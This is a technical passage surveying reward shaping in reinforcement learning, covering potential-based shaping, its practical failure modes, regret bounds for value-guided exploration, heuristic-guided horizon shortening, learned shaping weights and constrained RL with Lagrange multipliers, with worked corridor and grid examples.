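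In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a square grid and received a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. For the potential, they estimated each square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In another version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) write that well-chosen potentials of this kind greatly improved training efficiency in grid worlds but suit only simple tasks with a goal to reach.

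The head start also depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose that, in the task with 20 choices, the potential is the number of correct choices so far. A correct choice earns the agent about a point immediately, but the agent loses it when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero. Q-learning uses the immediate gain. REINFORCE, in the version that credits each action with all the rewards after it, adds up the gain and the later loss. In a failed episode, the credit for a choice is therefore minus the potential just before it, whether the choice was right or wrong. Until the first success, the adjustments to the network cancel out on average, and REINFORCE still gets no information about which choices are correct. Shaping helps algorithms that, like Q-learning, use the rewards from only one or a few steps and estimate the rest.

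### Potentials that depend on actions or time

A designer who has advice about an action, such as "go right in cell 3", may want to give that action its own potential, $\Phi(s,a)$. The shaping rewards then add up to minus the potential of the first action, which is no longer the same for every policy. In cell 3, the best return is 9.90 after going right and 9.70 after going left, because going left delays the prize by two steps. If the designer gives "right" a potential of 1 and "left" a potential of 0, the shaped returns are 8.90 and 9.70, so an agent that compares them goes left, against the advice. Bahrpeyma explains that the agent also has to use such advice when it chooses an action. If it adds the potentials back before comparing the two actions, it goes right.

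The designer may also want to change the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the order of the policies survives this if each step uses the potential in force at departure for the old state and the potential in force at arrival for the new one:

$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so these terms still cancel in the sum. However, the shaping is no longer equivalent to a choice of initial Q-values. Adamczyk and colleagues add that Devlin and Kudenko mainly studied randomly generated potentials and did not show better performance.

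Many researchers encourage agents to explore by giving them a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses are usually not differences in potential, so they can change the best policy. Bahrpeyma describes several corrections by Forbes and colleagues. One subtracts every bonus, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. A later one uses the agent's value estimates to adjust any bonus that would make an inferior action look as good as the best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, this later correction kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier ones did no better than unshaped exploration. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

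### Where the guarantee fails in practice

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose cell 0 of the corridor is a second exit with a prize of only 2. From cell 3 that exit is worth 1.96, against 9.90 for the exit at cell 5. Now suppose the potential comes from a neural network that outputs 10 for cell 0, while cell 5 still has a potential of 0. Leaving through cell 0 earns

$$0.99^2 \times 2 + 0.99^3 \times 10 - 3 = 8.66$$

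The better exit earns 6.90, so the agent should turn round and take the smaller prize. Setting the potential to 0 at both exits lowers the return from the worse one to −1.04, which restores the original gap of 7.94. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential may not be zero at terminal states, so the designer has to set it to zero there.

According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, when a time limit cuts an episode short, the last state also needs a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent keeps whatever potential it held when time ran out. This matters for algorithms that treat the cut as a true ending, with no later return.

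Stored data cause a different failure. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, and the potential may have changed since the agent took those steps. Suppose the potential was the cell number when the agent moved, and the designer has since doubled it. If the software updates the potential only for the cell the agent arrives in, the stored step from 3 to 4 earns $0.99 \times 8 - 3 = 4.92$, and the step from 4 back to 3 earns $0.99 \times 6 - 4 = 1.94$. Because both rewards are positive, shuttling between the two cells is worth about 344, compared with 10.86 for finishing, so the bicycle problem has returned. Using the current potential for both cells avoids this. However, Bahrpeyma notes that each revision of the potential then gives the agent a new learning problem, even though all of these problems have the same best policy.

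Reward normalisation can break the guarantee too. Dividing all rewards by a fixed positive number preserves it, but many implementations also clip large rewards or subtract a running average. Suppose the potential is ten times the cell number and the total reward is clipped to the range −1 to 1. A step forward from cell 3 gives 9.6, clipped to 1, and a step back gives −10.3, clipped to −1. Entering cell 5 from cell 4 gives $10 - 40 = -30$, also clipped to −1. From cell 3, shuttling is now worth 0.50 and finishing only 0.01.

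Subtracting the average reward from each step's reward favours longer episodes if the average is negative and shorter ones if it is positive. If the average so far is −0.2, subtracting it adds 0.2 to every step. This raises the return of an agent that shuttles forever by 20 and that of an agent that finishes in two steps by only 0.40, which is more than enough to reverse the original gap of 9.90. A designer who needs to clip or centre rewards can do so to the task reward first and add the shaping reward afterwards. The shaping then preserves the best policy for the altered task reward, though altering the task reward may itself have changed which policy is best.

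### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change the ranking of those states or, by the theorem, the best policy. But Müller and Kudenko found that it can determine whether an agent learns within its training budget.

The reason lies in the first few updates. If all Q-values start at $Q_{init}$, the first update raises the value of an action only when its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{init}$. Suppose the corridor also charges 1 per step and the Q-values start at 0. The correct step from 3 to 4 now earns $0.96 - 1 = -0.04$, so its Q-value drops below that of an action the agent has never tried. Müller and Kudenko correct this by shifting the potential:

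$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)Q_{init} - r$$

Here $r$ is the usual task reward for a step that does not end the episode. The shift adds $b$ to the reward for every such step. In the corridor, $b$ is 1, the potential falls by 100, and the step forward earns 0.96 again.

They first tested the shift on a grid where an agent with a table of Q-values had to reach the opposite corner within 250 steps. The potential measured the distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. With the only reward being 1 at the goal, they tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. The theorem covered all the shifts, but for each initial value only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps. The other shifts brought no improvement.

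With a reward of −1 per step and the right shift, some of the five runs learned very quickly and others didn't learn at all. Shifting the potential far below zero creates a large positive reward for entering any state with a potential of zero. In the corridor, the step from cell 4 into an exit would earn a shaping reward of 96. The grid agents received such a reward wherever the time limit had cut an episode short, and some kept returning to that spot instead of going to the goal.

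Müller and Kudenko then used DQN, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 per step. The potential was higher the more upright the pole. Agents with a shift $b$ at or below zero learned faster than agents without shaping and reached a better policy, while agents with a positive $b$ barely learned. In Mountain Car, the agent must rock a car back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1, the value that cancels the step penalty, did best. The sign of the best shift agrees with the theory in both tasks. Both tasks are small, though, and the designer can't calculate the shift exactly because a network's Q-values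 for unvisited states drift during training.

When the potential changes smoothly, the shaping reward can also have the wrong sign for small changes, and no constant shift fully solves this problem. A robot that moves from a potential of 4 to 4.03 has made progress, but its shaping reward is $0.99 \times 4.03 - 4 = -0.01$. At a potential of 4, any improvement smaller than about 0.04 earns a negative reward. When potentials are negative, slipping back slightly earns a positive reward. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko used exponentially growing potentials in all the experiments above. With these potentials and a suitable shift, the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is the same in every state.

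### Using the agent's own estimates as the potential

Adamczyk and colleagues avoid designing a potential at all. The ideal one is the optimal value function, and during training the agent already has an estimate of it, so their method uses that estimate multiplied by a scale $\eta$:

$$\Phi^{(n)}(s) = \eta \max_a Q^{(n)}(s,a)$$

The potential changes with every update $n$. Computing it requires no knowledge of the task and no extra environment steps, and adding it to an existing algorithm requires changing one line of code.

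For agents that store their values in a table, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning converges if the scale $\eta$ lies between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. They checked this on a 7-by-7 grid with $\gamma = 0.8$, where the upper limit is 0.11. A scale about three times that limit worked best, reducing the number of steps to convergence by roughly 20%. The steps were rounds of calculation by a program that already knew the environment's rules, so the result doesn't show that an agent would need less experience.

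The larger test used DQN on 40 Atari games, with 10 million environment steps per run and five runs for each of seven scales from 0 to 10. With the best non-zero scale for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance, and a scale of about 2 did best overall. Shaping also improved a different algorithm, TD3, on a pendulum swing-up task.

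The convergence proof does not cover the Atari runs, because at their discount factor of 0.99 the upper limit on the scale is 0.005, and the smallest non-zero scale tried was 0.5, 100 times that limit. Choosing the best of six scales after seeing the scores also tends to exaggerate the gain, because with only five runs per scale, one will often look best by luck.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better guidance. For TD(0), the simplest algorithm for learning values, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1+\eta$ and dividing the rewards by the same number. At a scale of $\eta = 2$, the agent would learn from a third of the reward at three times the learning rate. For an algorithm closer to the one in their experiments, shaping also adds a term that acts on the differences between the agent's Q-values. The Atari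 agents used the standard DQN settings, so retuning the learning rate might have produced part of the improvement without shaping.

The search for a good scale also took a lot of compute, about 1,600 GPU-days. Trying all seven scales on a new game uses seven times as many environment steps as training with one.

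## How much extra rewards speed up learning, and what inexact ones cost

Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the theorem doesn't establish how much experience a good potential would save. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) calculated the saving for agents that store their estimates in a table. They also note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Most write extra rewards by hand that may change the best policy, so it matters how much harm an inexact one can do.

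### Excluding parts of the search

An agent without hints may have to visit every state at least once, because the reward could be anywhere. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. An agent that doesn't know where the goal is has to explore the irrelevant half of the maze too.

The hint in their analysis is a guess $\tilde V(s)$ at the optimal value $V^*(s)$, which is the return from state $s$ under the best policy. The guess can be wrong, as long as some number $\beta \geq 1$ satisfies

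$$V^*(s) \leq \beta \tilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

With $\beta = 1.5$, for example, every guess must be at least two thirds of the true value.

Gupta and colleagues build the guess into UCBVI, an existing algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. From all its experience so far, the agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward for each action. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action.
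3. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it computes the value of each state from these estimates and the increased rewards.
4. It plays an episode, always choosing the action that looks best.

With high probability, the bonuses keep the estimates at or above the true values, so an action that looks best is either good or one the agent hasn't tried often enough. Without a guess at the values, the bonus has to allow for any value up to $H$, the number of steps in an episode, because each step can earn at most 1. Gupta and colleagues instead scale the bonus by the guess and cap the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

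The cap keeps the agent from exploring half of the maze. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the starting cell is worth 0.50 and the goal is to the right. The first cell on the left is then worth 0.40, because the agent would have to step back to the start. If the designer's guess for that cell is 0.30 and $\beta$ is 1.5, the cap is 0.45. The agent's estimate for stepping left is therefore at most $0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.36$ plus the bonus for that step, while its estimate for stepping right never falls below 0.50. Once the bonus for stepping left drops below 0.14, the agent stops going left and never explores the cells beyond.

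A guess of 0.40 for the same cell would be exactly right, but it would slow the agent down. It raises the cap to 0.60 and shrinks the gap from 0.14 to 0.02, so the agent needs about 49 times as many visits before the bonus is small enough. This happens because $\beta$ has to cover the worst guess anywhere in the maze, so one badly underestimated state loosens the cap everywhere. Gupta and colleagues list this sensitivity to outliers as a limitation.

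Their main result bounds the regret, which is the total return the agent loses over $T$ episodes compared with following the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_t}(s_0)\big) \;\lesssim\; H\,\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T} \;+\; \text{terms that grow only with } \log T$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in episode $t$, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the highest guess. $S_{\text{remain}}$ contains the states that the guess does not exclude. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per episode. The number of episodes the agent needs to bring that average down to a given level is proportional to the number of remaining states, so excluding half the maze halves the number of episodes needed.

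The smaller bonus can save more episodes. If episodes last 100 steps but the highest value is only 10, an exact guess with $\beta = 1.5$ gives a factor of 15 in the regret bound, compared with 100 for an unguided agent. The number of episodes depends on the square of this factor, so it falls by a factor of about 44. These figures come from upper bounds and don't predict the actual regret. In a short training run, the logarithmic terms can also be larger than the main term.

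The agent still learns the best policy for the task reward despite the inexact guess, because the bonuses fade as it gains experience and a cap above the true value still lets the estimate settle at that value. Gupta and colleagues compared this with adding the guess to the reward at every step, as many practical systems do. With a misleading guess, the agent that received a permanent extra reward got stuck, while the agent with fading bonuses reached the goal.

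All this depends on $\beta$ being high enough. Suppose the agent is at a junction where the right-hand cell is worth 0.625 and the left-hand cell, which leads to a smaller prize, is worth 0.45. The designer's guess for the right-hand cell is 0.42. With $\beta = 1.5$, the cap on that cell is 0.63, so the agent can learn its true value. With $\beta = 1$, the agent can never value it above 0.42. If the cap on the left-hand cell is at least 0.45, the agent will settle on the smaller prize once the bonus for stepping right has faded, and more experience will not correct the mistake.

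Setting $\beta$ too high only slows learning, so a cautious designer would rather set it too high than too low. She can also let the algorithm try several values, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and favour those that bring higher returns. The regret guarantee then holds as long as the largest candidate is high enough, but the bound is weaker.

Gupta and colleagues ran experiments in three small mazes (an open grid and two with corridors), using three random seeds per experiment. They made the guesses by multiplying the true value of each state by a random factor. Using both the cap and the scaled bonus gave the lowest regret, usually followed by the cap alone. The benefit was large in the double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the half behind it is useless, and much smaller in the single corridor, where the agent can rule out little. Setting $\beta$ to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference,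 but much less accurate guesses slowed learning, especially in the corridors.

In another test, they added random noise to the guesses, which probably pushed some of them below the level the theory requires. Performance got worse as the noise increased but stayed better than without shaping. Replacing the exact visit counts with a neural network's estimate, as a large problem would require, made learning considerably slower.

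The experiments start from the true optimal values, which a designer doesn't have. Gupta and colleagues suggest approximating them with, for example, the distance to a goal whose position is roughly known, or the value function a robot learned in simulation. They say a guess that contains no information about the optimal values can't help.

### Shortening the horizon

A guess at the optimal values can also reduce the experience an agent needs by letting it look less far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the experience needed grows at least with the square of the horizon. Episodes in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, lasted about 20,000 steps on average.

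Their method takes a guess $h(s)$, which they call a heuristic, and a mixing coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It changes both the reward and the discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

The lower discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards, and the extra reward makes up for this with the heuristic's estimate of their value. The agent acts in the ordinary environment, and the software adds $(\gamma - \tilde\gamma)h(s')$ to each recorded reward before training on it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the new discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ is 0.891, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9.

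The two changes only work together. In the corridor from the previous section, entering cell 5 ends the episode and earns 10, so the true values are 10 for cell 4 and 9.90 for cell 3. Suppose the heuristic is exactly right and $\lambda = 0.9$. Entering cell 4 then earns an extra 0.99 and entering cell 3 an extra 0.98. From cell 3, the agent's two options have these returns:

| Discount factor | Finishing | Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 |
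|---|---|---|
| Lowered to 0.891 | 9.90 | 9.04 |
| Left at 0.99 | 10.89 | 98.51 |

If the designer adds the reward but forgets to lower the discount factor, the agent never finishes, even though the heuristic is perfect.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any policy $\pi$ the agent might learn, the gap to the best possible return splits into two parts:

$$V^* - V^{\pi} = \text{Regret}(h,\lambda,\pi) + \text{Bias}(h,\lambda,\pi)$$

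Regret here is how far the policy falls short of the best one for the altered problem. It is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. Bias is the loss from solving the altered problem instead of the original. It is zero if either the heuristic equals the optimal value function or $\lambda = 1$, since $\lambda = 1$ restores the original reward and discount factor.

Between these extremes, Cheng and colleagues bound the bias. If the heuristic is never further than $\varepsilon$ from the true value, ignoring any constant offset, then

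$$\text{Bias} \leq \left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 \varepsilon$$

The fraction in brackets is the old horizon divided by the new one. If the experience needed grows with the square of the horizon, the factor that multiplies the heuristic's error in the bound is therefore the same factor by which training gets shorter. For $\gamma = 0.99$:

| $\lambda$ | Effective horizon | Bound on the bias |
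|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | none needed, since the bias is zero |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | $4\varepsilon$ |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | $119\varepsilon$ |
| 0 | 1 step | $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$ |

The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but at $\lambda = 0.9$ an error of 1% of that maximum gives a bound of 119, which is more than the agent could lose. The actual loss depends on where the errors are. In one example, the agent moves along a row of ten cells. The best policy is to go right, past a penalty, but there is a small reward nearby on the left. Cheng and colleagues tried two heuristics, the value function of a short-sighted policy and that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earned less from the starting cell, but its values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal ones. The agent found the best policy with this heuristic even at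 $\lambda = 0.5$. It did not with the short-sighted policy's values, although it is guaranteed to do so as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

The heuristic should be high along the path that the best policy takes, and elsewhere it should not exceed the reward the agent can get. The value function of any real policy meets the second condition, because the agent could always follow that policy. Cheng and colleagues add the heuristic to the agent's reward, so an overestimate can lead the agent to the wrong place. In the maze the danger was an underestimate, because Gupta and colleagues use the guess as a ceiling, and one that is too low can keep the agent from finding the goal.

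Because a poor heuristic causes lasting damage only if $\lambda$ stays below 1, their method raises $\lambda$ during training. They tested it on five simulated robots using SAC, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm for control, with 30 random seeds per setting. In one task, an arm had to reach a target, with a penalty of 1 for every time step when the arm was not at the target and a heuristic based on its distance from the target. Plain SAC and SAC with potential-based shaping struggled, while the new method learned much faster and reached the best performance.

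For the other four robots, Cheng and colleagues fitted the heuristic to data from partly trained agents. This again sped up learning, but only slightly for one robot, and another may have settled on a worse policy. Shortening the horizon without a heuristic did not help. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, which Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of rewards.

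Cheng and colleagues treated the data from the partly trained agents as already available, so these savings don't count the environment steps needed to collect it. The savings also leave out the work of tuning the schedule for $\lambda$ separately for each task and heuristic. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the best schedule kept $\lambda$ close to 0.95 throughout, and raising it above 0.98 made performance worse. The guarantee of zero bias at $\lambda = 1$ therefore never applied to the best Hopper agents, which did better with some bias on a limited budget.

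### When a means becomes an end

The shuttling agent received a reward for being near the prize and had no reason to collect it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study the general form of this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They ask how much harm results when a reward function slightly confuses terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which are steps towards terminal ones.

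Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | True reward | "Move" | "Stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\epsilon$ | Remains there |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Leads to the terminal goal | Remains there |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The measure of success is the average reward per step over an unlimited run. The best policy always moves. It waits about $1/\epsilon$ steps in the common state, pays 1 at the instrumental goal, collects $M$ and starts again, so its average is

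$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by raising the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. A full round now earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays there forever, and its policy is the worst possible under the true reward. Any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal has this effect, even though the real goal's reward is much larger, because the agent can collect that larger reward only once in about a hundred steps.

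Marklund and colleagues model the confusion as a mixture of the true reward and the optimal value function. The value function includes future reward, so it is almost as high at the instrumental goal as at the terminal one. In the example above, if the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.1 and the terminal goal 99.0. A reward function that puts just over 2% of the weight on the value function and the rest on the true reward is enough to produce the worst policy. They prove more generally that any positive weight on the value function, however small, produces the worst policy whenever $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

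Potential-based shaping can safely use the same value function because it rewards the agent only for changes in value. Cheng and colleagues reward the agent directly for the value of a state, but lower the discount factor to compensate.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some easily revisited states have a high value but a low reward. As evidence from a larger environment, they cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games from rewards fitted to human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key that it needs to complete the level, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high near the key, so the agent stayed on the top rung.

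Human judgements can easily lead to such a reward. Someone who prefers a clip of the agent near the top of the ladder may be thinking of what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps in this way, and the learning algorithm assumes they are judging only the immediate reward, it learns the value function itself as the reward. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this reward produces the worst policy in their example for any $M$ above 1.02.

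### Learning how far to trust an extra reward

If a designer doesn't know whether her extra reward is harmful, she can try to learn how much weight to give it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping reward $f$ by a weight $z_\phi$, which can be different for every state and action and can be negative:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

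The weights come from a function with parameters $\phi$, such as a neural network. Training is a bi-level optimisation problem. At the lower level, the policy learns from the combined reward $\tilde r$. At the upper level, the weights change so that the resulting policy earns more of the task reward $r$ alone. Hu and colleagues solve this problem by updating the policy and the weights in turn.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between A, which earns a task reward of 1, and B, which earns nothing. A shaping reward mistakenly gives 1 for B. If the shaping reward has a weight of 1, both choices earn the same total, so training favours neither. The upper level then calculates how a slightly higher weight would have changed the last policy update. A higher weight would have made B more likely and reduced the task reward, so the upper level lowers the weight. The agent then starts to favour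 A. If the weight drops below zero, the shaping reward becomes a penalty for choosing B and speeds up learning.

The hard part is calculating how the weights affect the policy, since they act on it only through training. For policy parameters $\theta'$ after an update, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi J = \nabla_{\theta'} J \cdot \nabla_\phi \theta'$$

where $J$ is the expected task return. Hu and colleagues offer three approximations. The simplest feeds the weights to the policy network as an extra input, so that their effect can be read off directly. Another differentiates through the latest policy update, as in the example above. The last also carries forward the effects of earlier updates, which means storing how every policy parameter depends on every parameter of the weight function. For 10,000 policy parameters and 1,000 weight parameters, that is 10 million numbers to update each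 time, and the update also uses second derivatives.

Hu and colleagues tested their methods on a pole-balancing task and on simulated robots. On the pole task, the only task reward was −1 when the pole fell, and the shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the helpful direction. They report that their methods made full use of helpful shaping rewards. When they deliberately supplied harmful ones, the agents still learned good policies, because the weights on the shaping reward suppressed or reversed it.

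The upper level needs some task reward to learn from before it can reverse a bad shaping reward. In the task with 20 choices, every episode before the first success has a task return of zero. Until then, the upper level has no evidence that a shaping reward is misleading, and the agent follows that reward with the initial weights. In the pole task, this evidence is available from the first episode because the pole keeps falling. The pole task therefore doesn't test the case where a designer most needs an extra reward, which is when early episodes earn no task reward.

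*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that the method needs a useful shaping reward to start from. This objection is too strong if harmful rewards can be reversed, but it holds in states where the shaping reward is zero, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. The paper proposes using a second learning agent to construct the shaping reward from scratch.

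Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, also address this gap. Their starting point is a proof that potential-based shaping leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. They give the task reward $r$ and the designer's extra reward $f$ learned weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and add a learned term $g$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = w_1\,r(s,a) + w_2\,f(s,a) + g(s,a)$$

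If the extra reward is misleading, the upper level can set $w_2$ to zero. The learned term can add rewards where the designer supplied none.

Many reward functions can lead to the same best policy, including one that ignores the designer's hints and is as sparse as the original. To favour those that are easier to learn from, the method also learns the discount factor $\hat\gamma$ and penalises high values of it:

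$$\max_{\phi,\,\hat\gamma}\; J\big(\theta(\phi,\hat\gamma)\big) - c\,\hat\gamma$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the two weights and the parameters of $g$, $\theta(\phi,\hat\gamma)$ is the policy that training produces, $J$ is its return under the task reward and the original discount factor, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward function to work with a low discount factor, its rewards must reflect soon after each action whether the action was good. Penalising sparse rewards would not be enough, because a reward of −1 for every step before the goal is dense but doesn't indicate which way to go. Cheng and colleagues also shorten the horizon, but they compensate with a given heuristic, whereas here the reward function has to adapt.

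The learned reward can also correct faults in the learning algorithm. Most policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, leave out a mathematically required discount factor, which can lead to a worse policy. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues prove that if the reward function is flexible enough, some choice of reward function and discount factor makes the faulty update equal to the correct one. The reward makes up for the agent's limits, as in Sorg's experiments. But this method improves a single reward function by following a gradient instead of searching through a list of candidates.

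Gupta, Chandak and colleagues report that their method performed consistently well in tests ranging from small problems to high-dimensional control tasks, whether the extra rewards were helpful or harmful. They also found that potential-based shaping often made learning significantly worse in some settings.

The gradient takes a lot of computation, though. Their method assumes that the lower level has converged to a stable policy and uses implicit differentiation to work out how that policy would change with the reward. Doing this exactly requires the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter of the policy. For a network with a million parameters, the table would have a trillion entries, so large problems require approximations. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method that avoids the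 table, and lists reward shaping as one application. It also states that the problem makes sense only if the combined reward has a single best policy or all its best policies earn the same task reward. The choice between A and B violates this condition when the weight is 1, because A and B tie under the combined reward but not under the task reward.

Changing the reward during training creates another difficulty, because the agent has to keep adapting. According to Bahrpeyma, how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning is unresolved.

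Both methods evaluate an extra reward by the task reward, so they can't correct a task reward that is wrong. The CARLA driving reward, for example, is higher for crashing halfway through a drive than for staying parked. If an extra reward for caution led the car to stay parked, the upper level would reduce that extra reward's weight.

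## Setting requirements as constraints instead of penalties

In the CARLA reward, the penalty for damage is far too small compared with the reward for progress. A designer with several requirements has to choose a penalty weight for each, and can't choose the weights separately, because a heavier penalty for one changes what the agent will give up to meet the others. She has to train an agent on a combination of weights to find out what it does.

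### The search for penalty weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured the cost of this search in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which is also chapter 7 of Roy's thesis. They worked at the video game company Ubisoft, and their test environment, Arena, is a game world in which an agent has to reach a goal tile. On the way, it should look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and keep its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. The usual approach subtracts a penalty at every step where the agent breaks a requirement:

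$$R' = R - w_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{not looking}] - w_2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{in lava}] - w_3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{low energy}]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it, and many also did well at the task. When the lava requirement was added, only two of 49 agents met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did, after about a billion environment steps in total. The grid was coarse and had only one agent per combination, so a good combination may lie between the values tested, or may have failed through bad luck.

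A penalty weight that works in one environment may not work in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed weights on five simulated tasks. The largest tested weight at which agents kept at least three quarters of their unpenalised return ranged from 1 to 30, depending on the task.

A more basic problem is that a weight sets how much return the agent loses per violation, while the designer usually wants to limit how often violations happen. Suppose a shortcut through lava earns a return of 10 and a detour earns 8. Both take 100 steps, and 20 of the shortcut's steps are in lava. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of $w$ per lava step lowers the shortcut's return to $10 - 20w$. The best policy always takes the shortcut if $w$ is below 0.1, with 20% of its steps in lava, and never takes it if $w$ is above 0.1. A designer who accepts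 1% would get the highest return, 8.1 on average, from an agent that takes the shortcut on one trip in 20. No weight makes that policy the only best one, because at exactly 0.1 every mixture of the two routes earns the same return.

### Limits on how often something happens

The alternative is to state the level directly. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions $C_k$ and limits $d_k$ to the usual states, actions and rewards:

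$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \leq d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the average discounted return of policy $\pi$, and $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the same quantity with costs in place of rewards. The best policy may have to choose between actions at random, like the agent that takes the shortcut on one trip in 20.

Limits can be as hard to choose as weights when the costs have no natural scale. In experiments on simulated robots that Roy and colleagues cite, researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find out what costs were typical. Roy and colleagues avoid this by allowing only cost functions that are 1 at a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the frequency of the behaviour, so "in lava for at most 1% of steps" becomes a limit of 0.01. To require a behaviour, the designer limits its absence,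 for instance by allowing the agent to look away from the marker on at most 10% of steps.

### How the multiplier sets the weight

The learning algorithm still needs a single number to maximise. It gets one from the Lagrangian, which combines the return with the amount by which the agent exceeds each limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \geq 0$$

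The weights $\lambda_k$ are Lagrange multipliers. Training alternates between two updates. The policy update raises $\mathcal{L}$, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$. The multiplier update lowers $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_k - d_k)\big)$$

where $\hat J_k$ is the frequency observed in recent steps and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit on lava is 1% of steps, the agent has spent 20% of its recent steps there, the multiplier is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The new multiplier is

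$$0.5 + 0.1 \times (0.20 - 0.01) = 0.519$$

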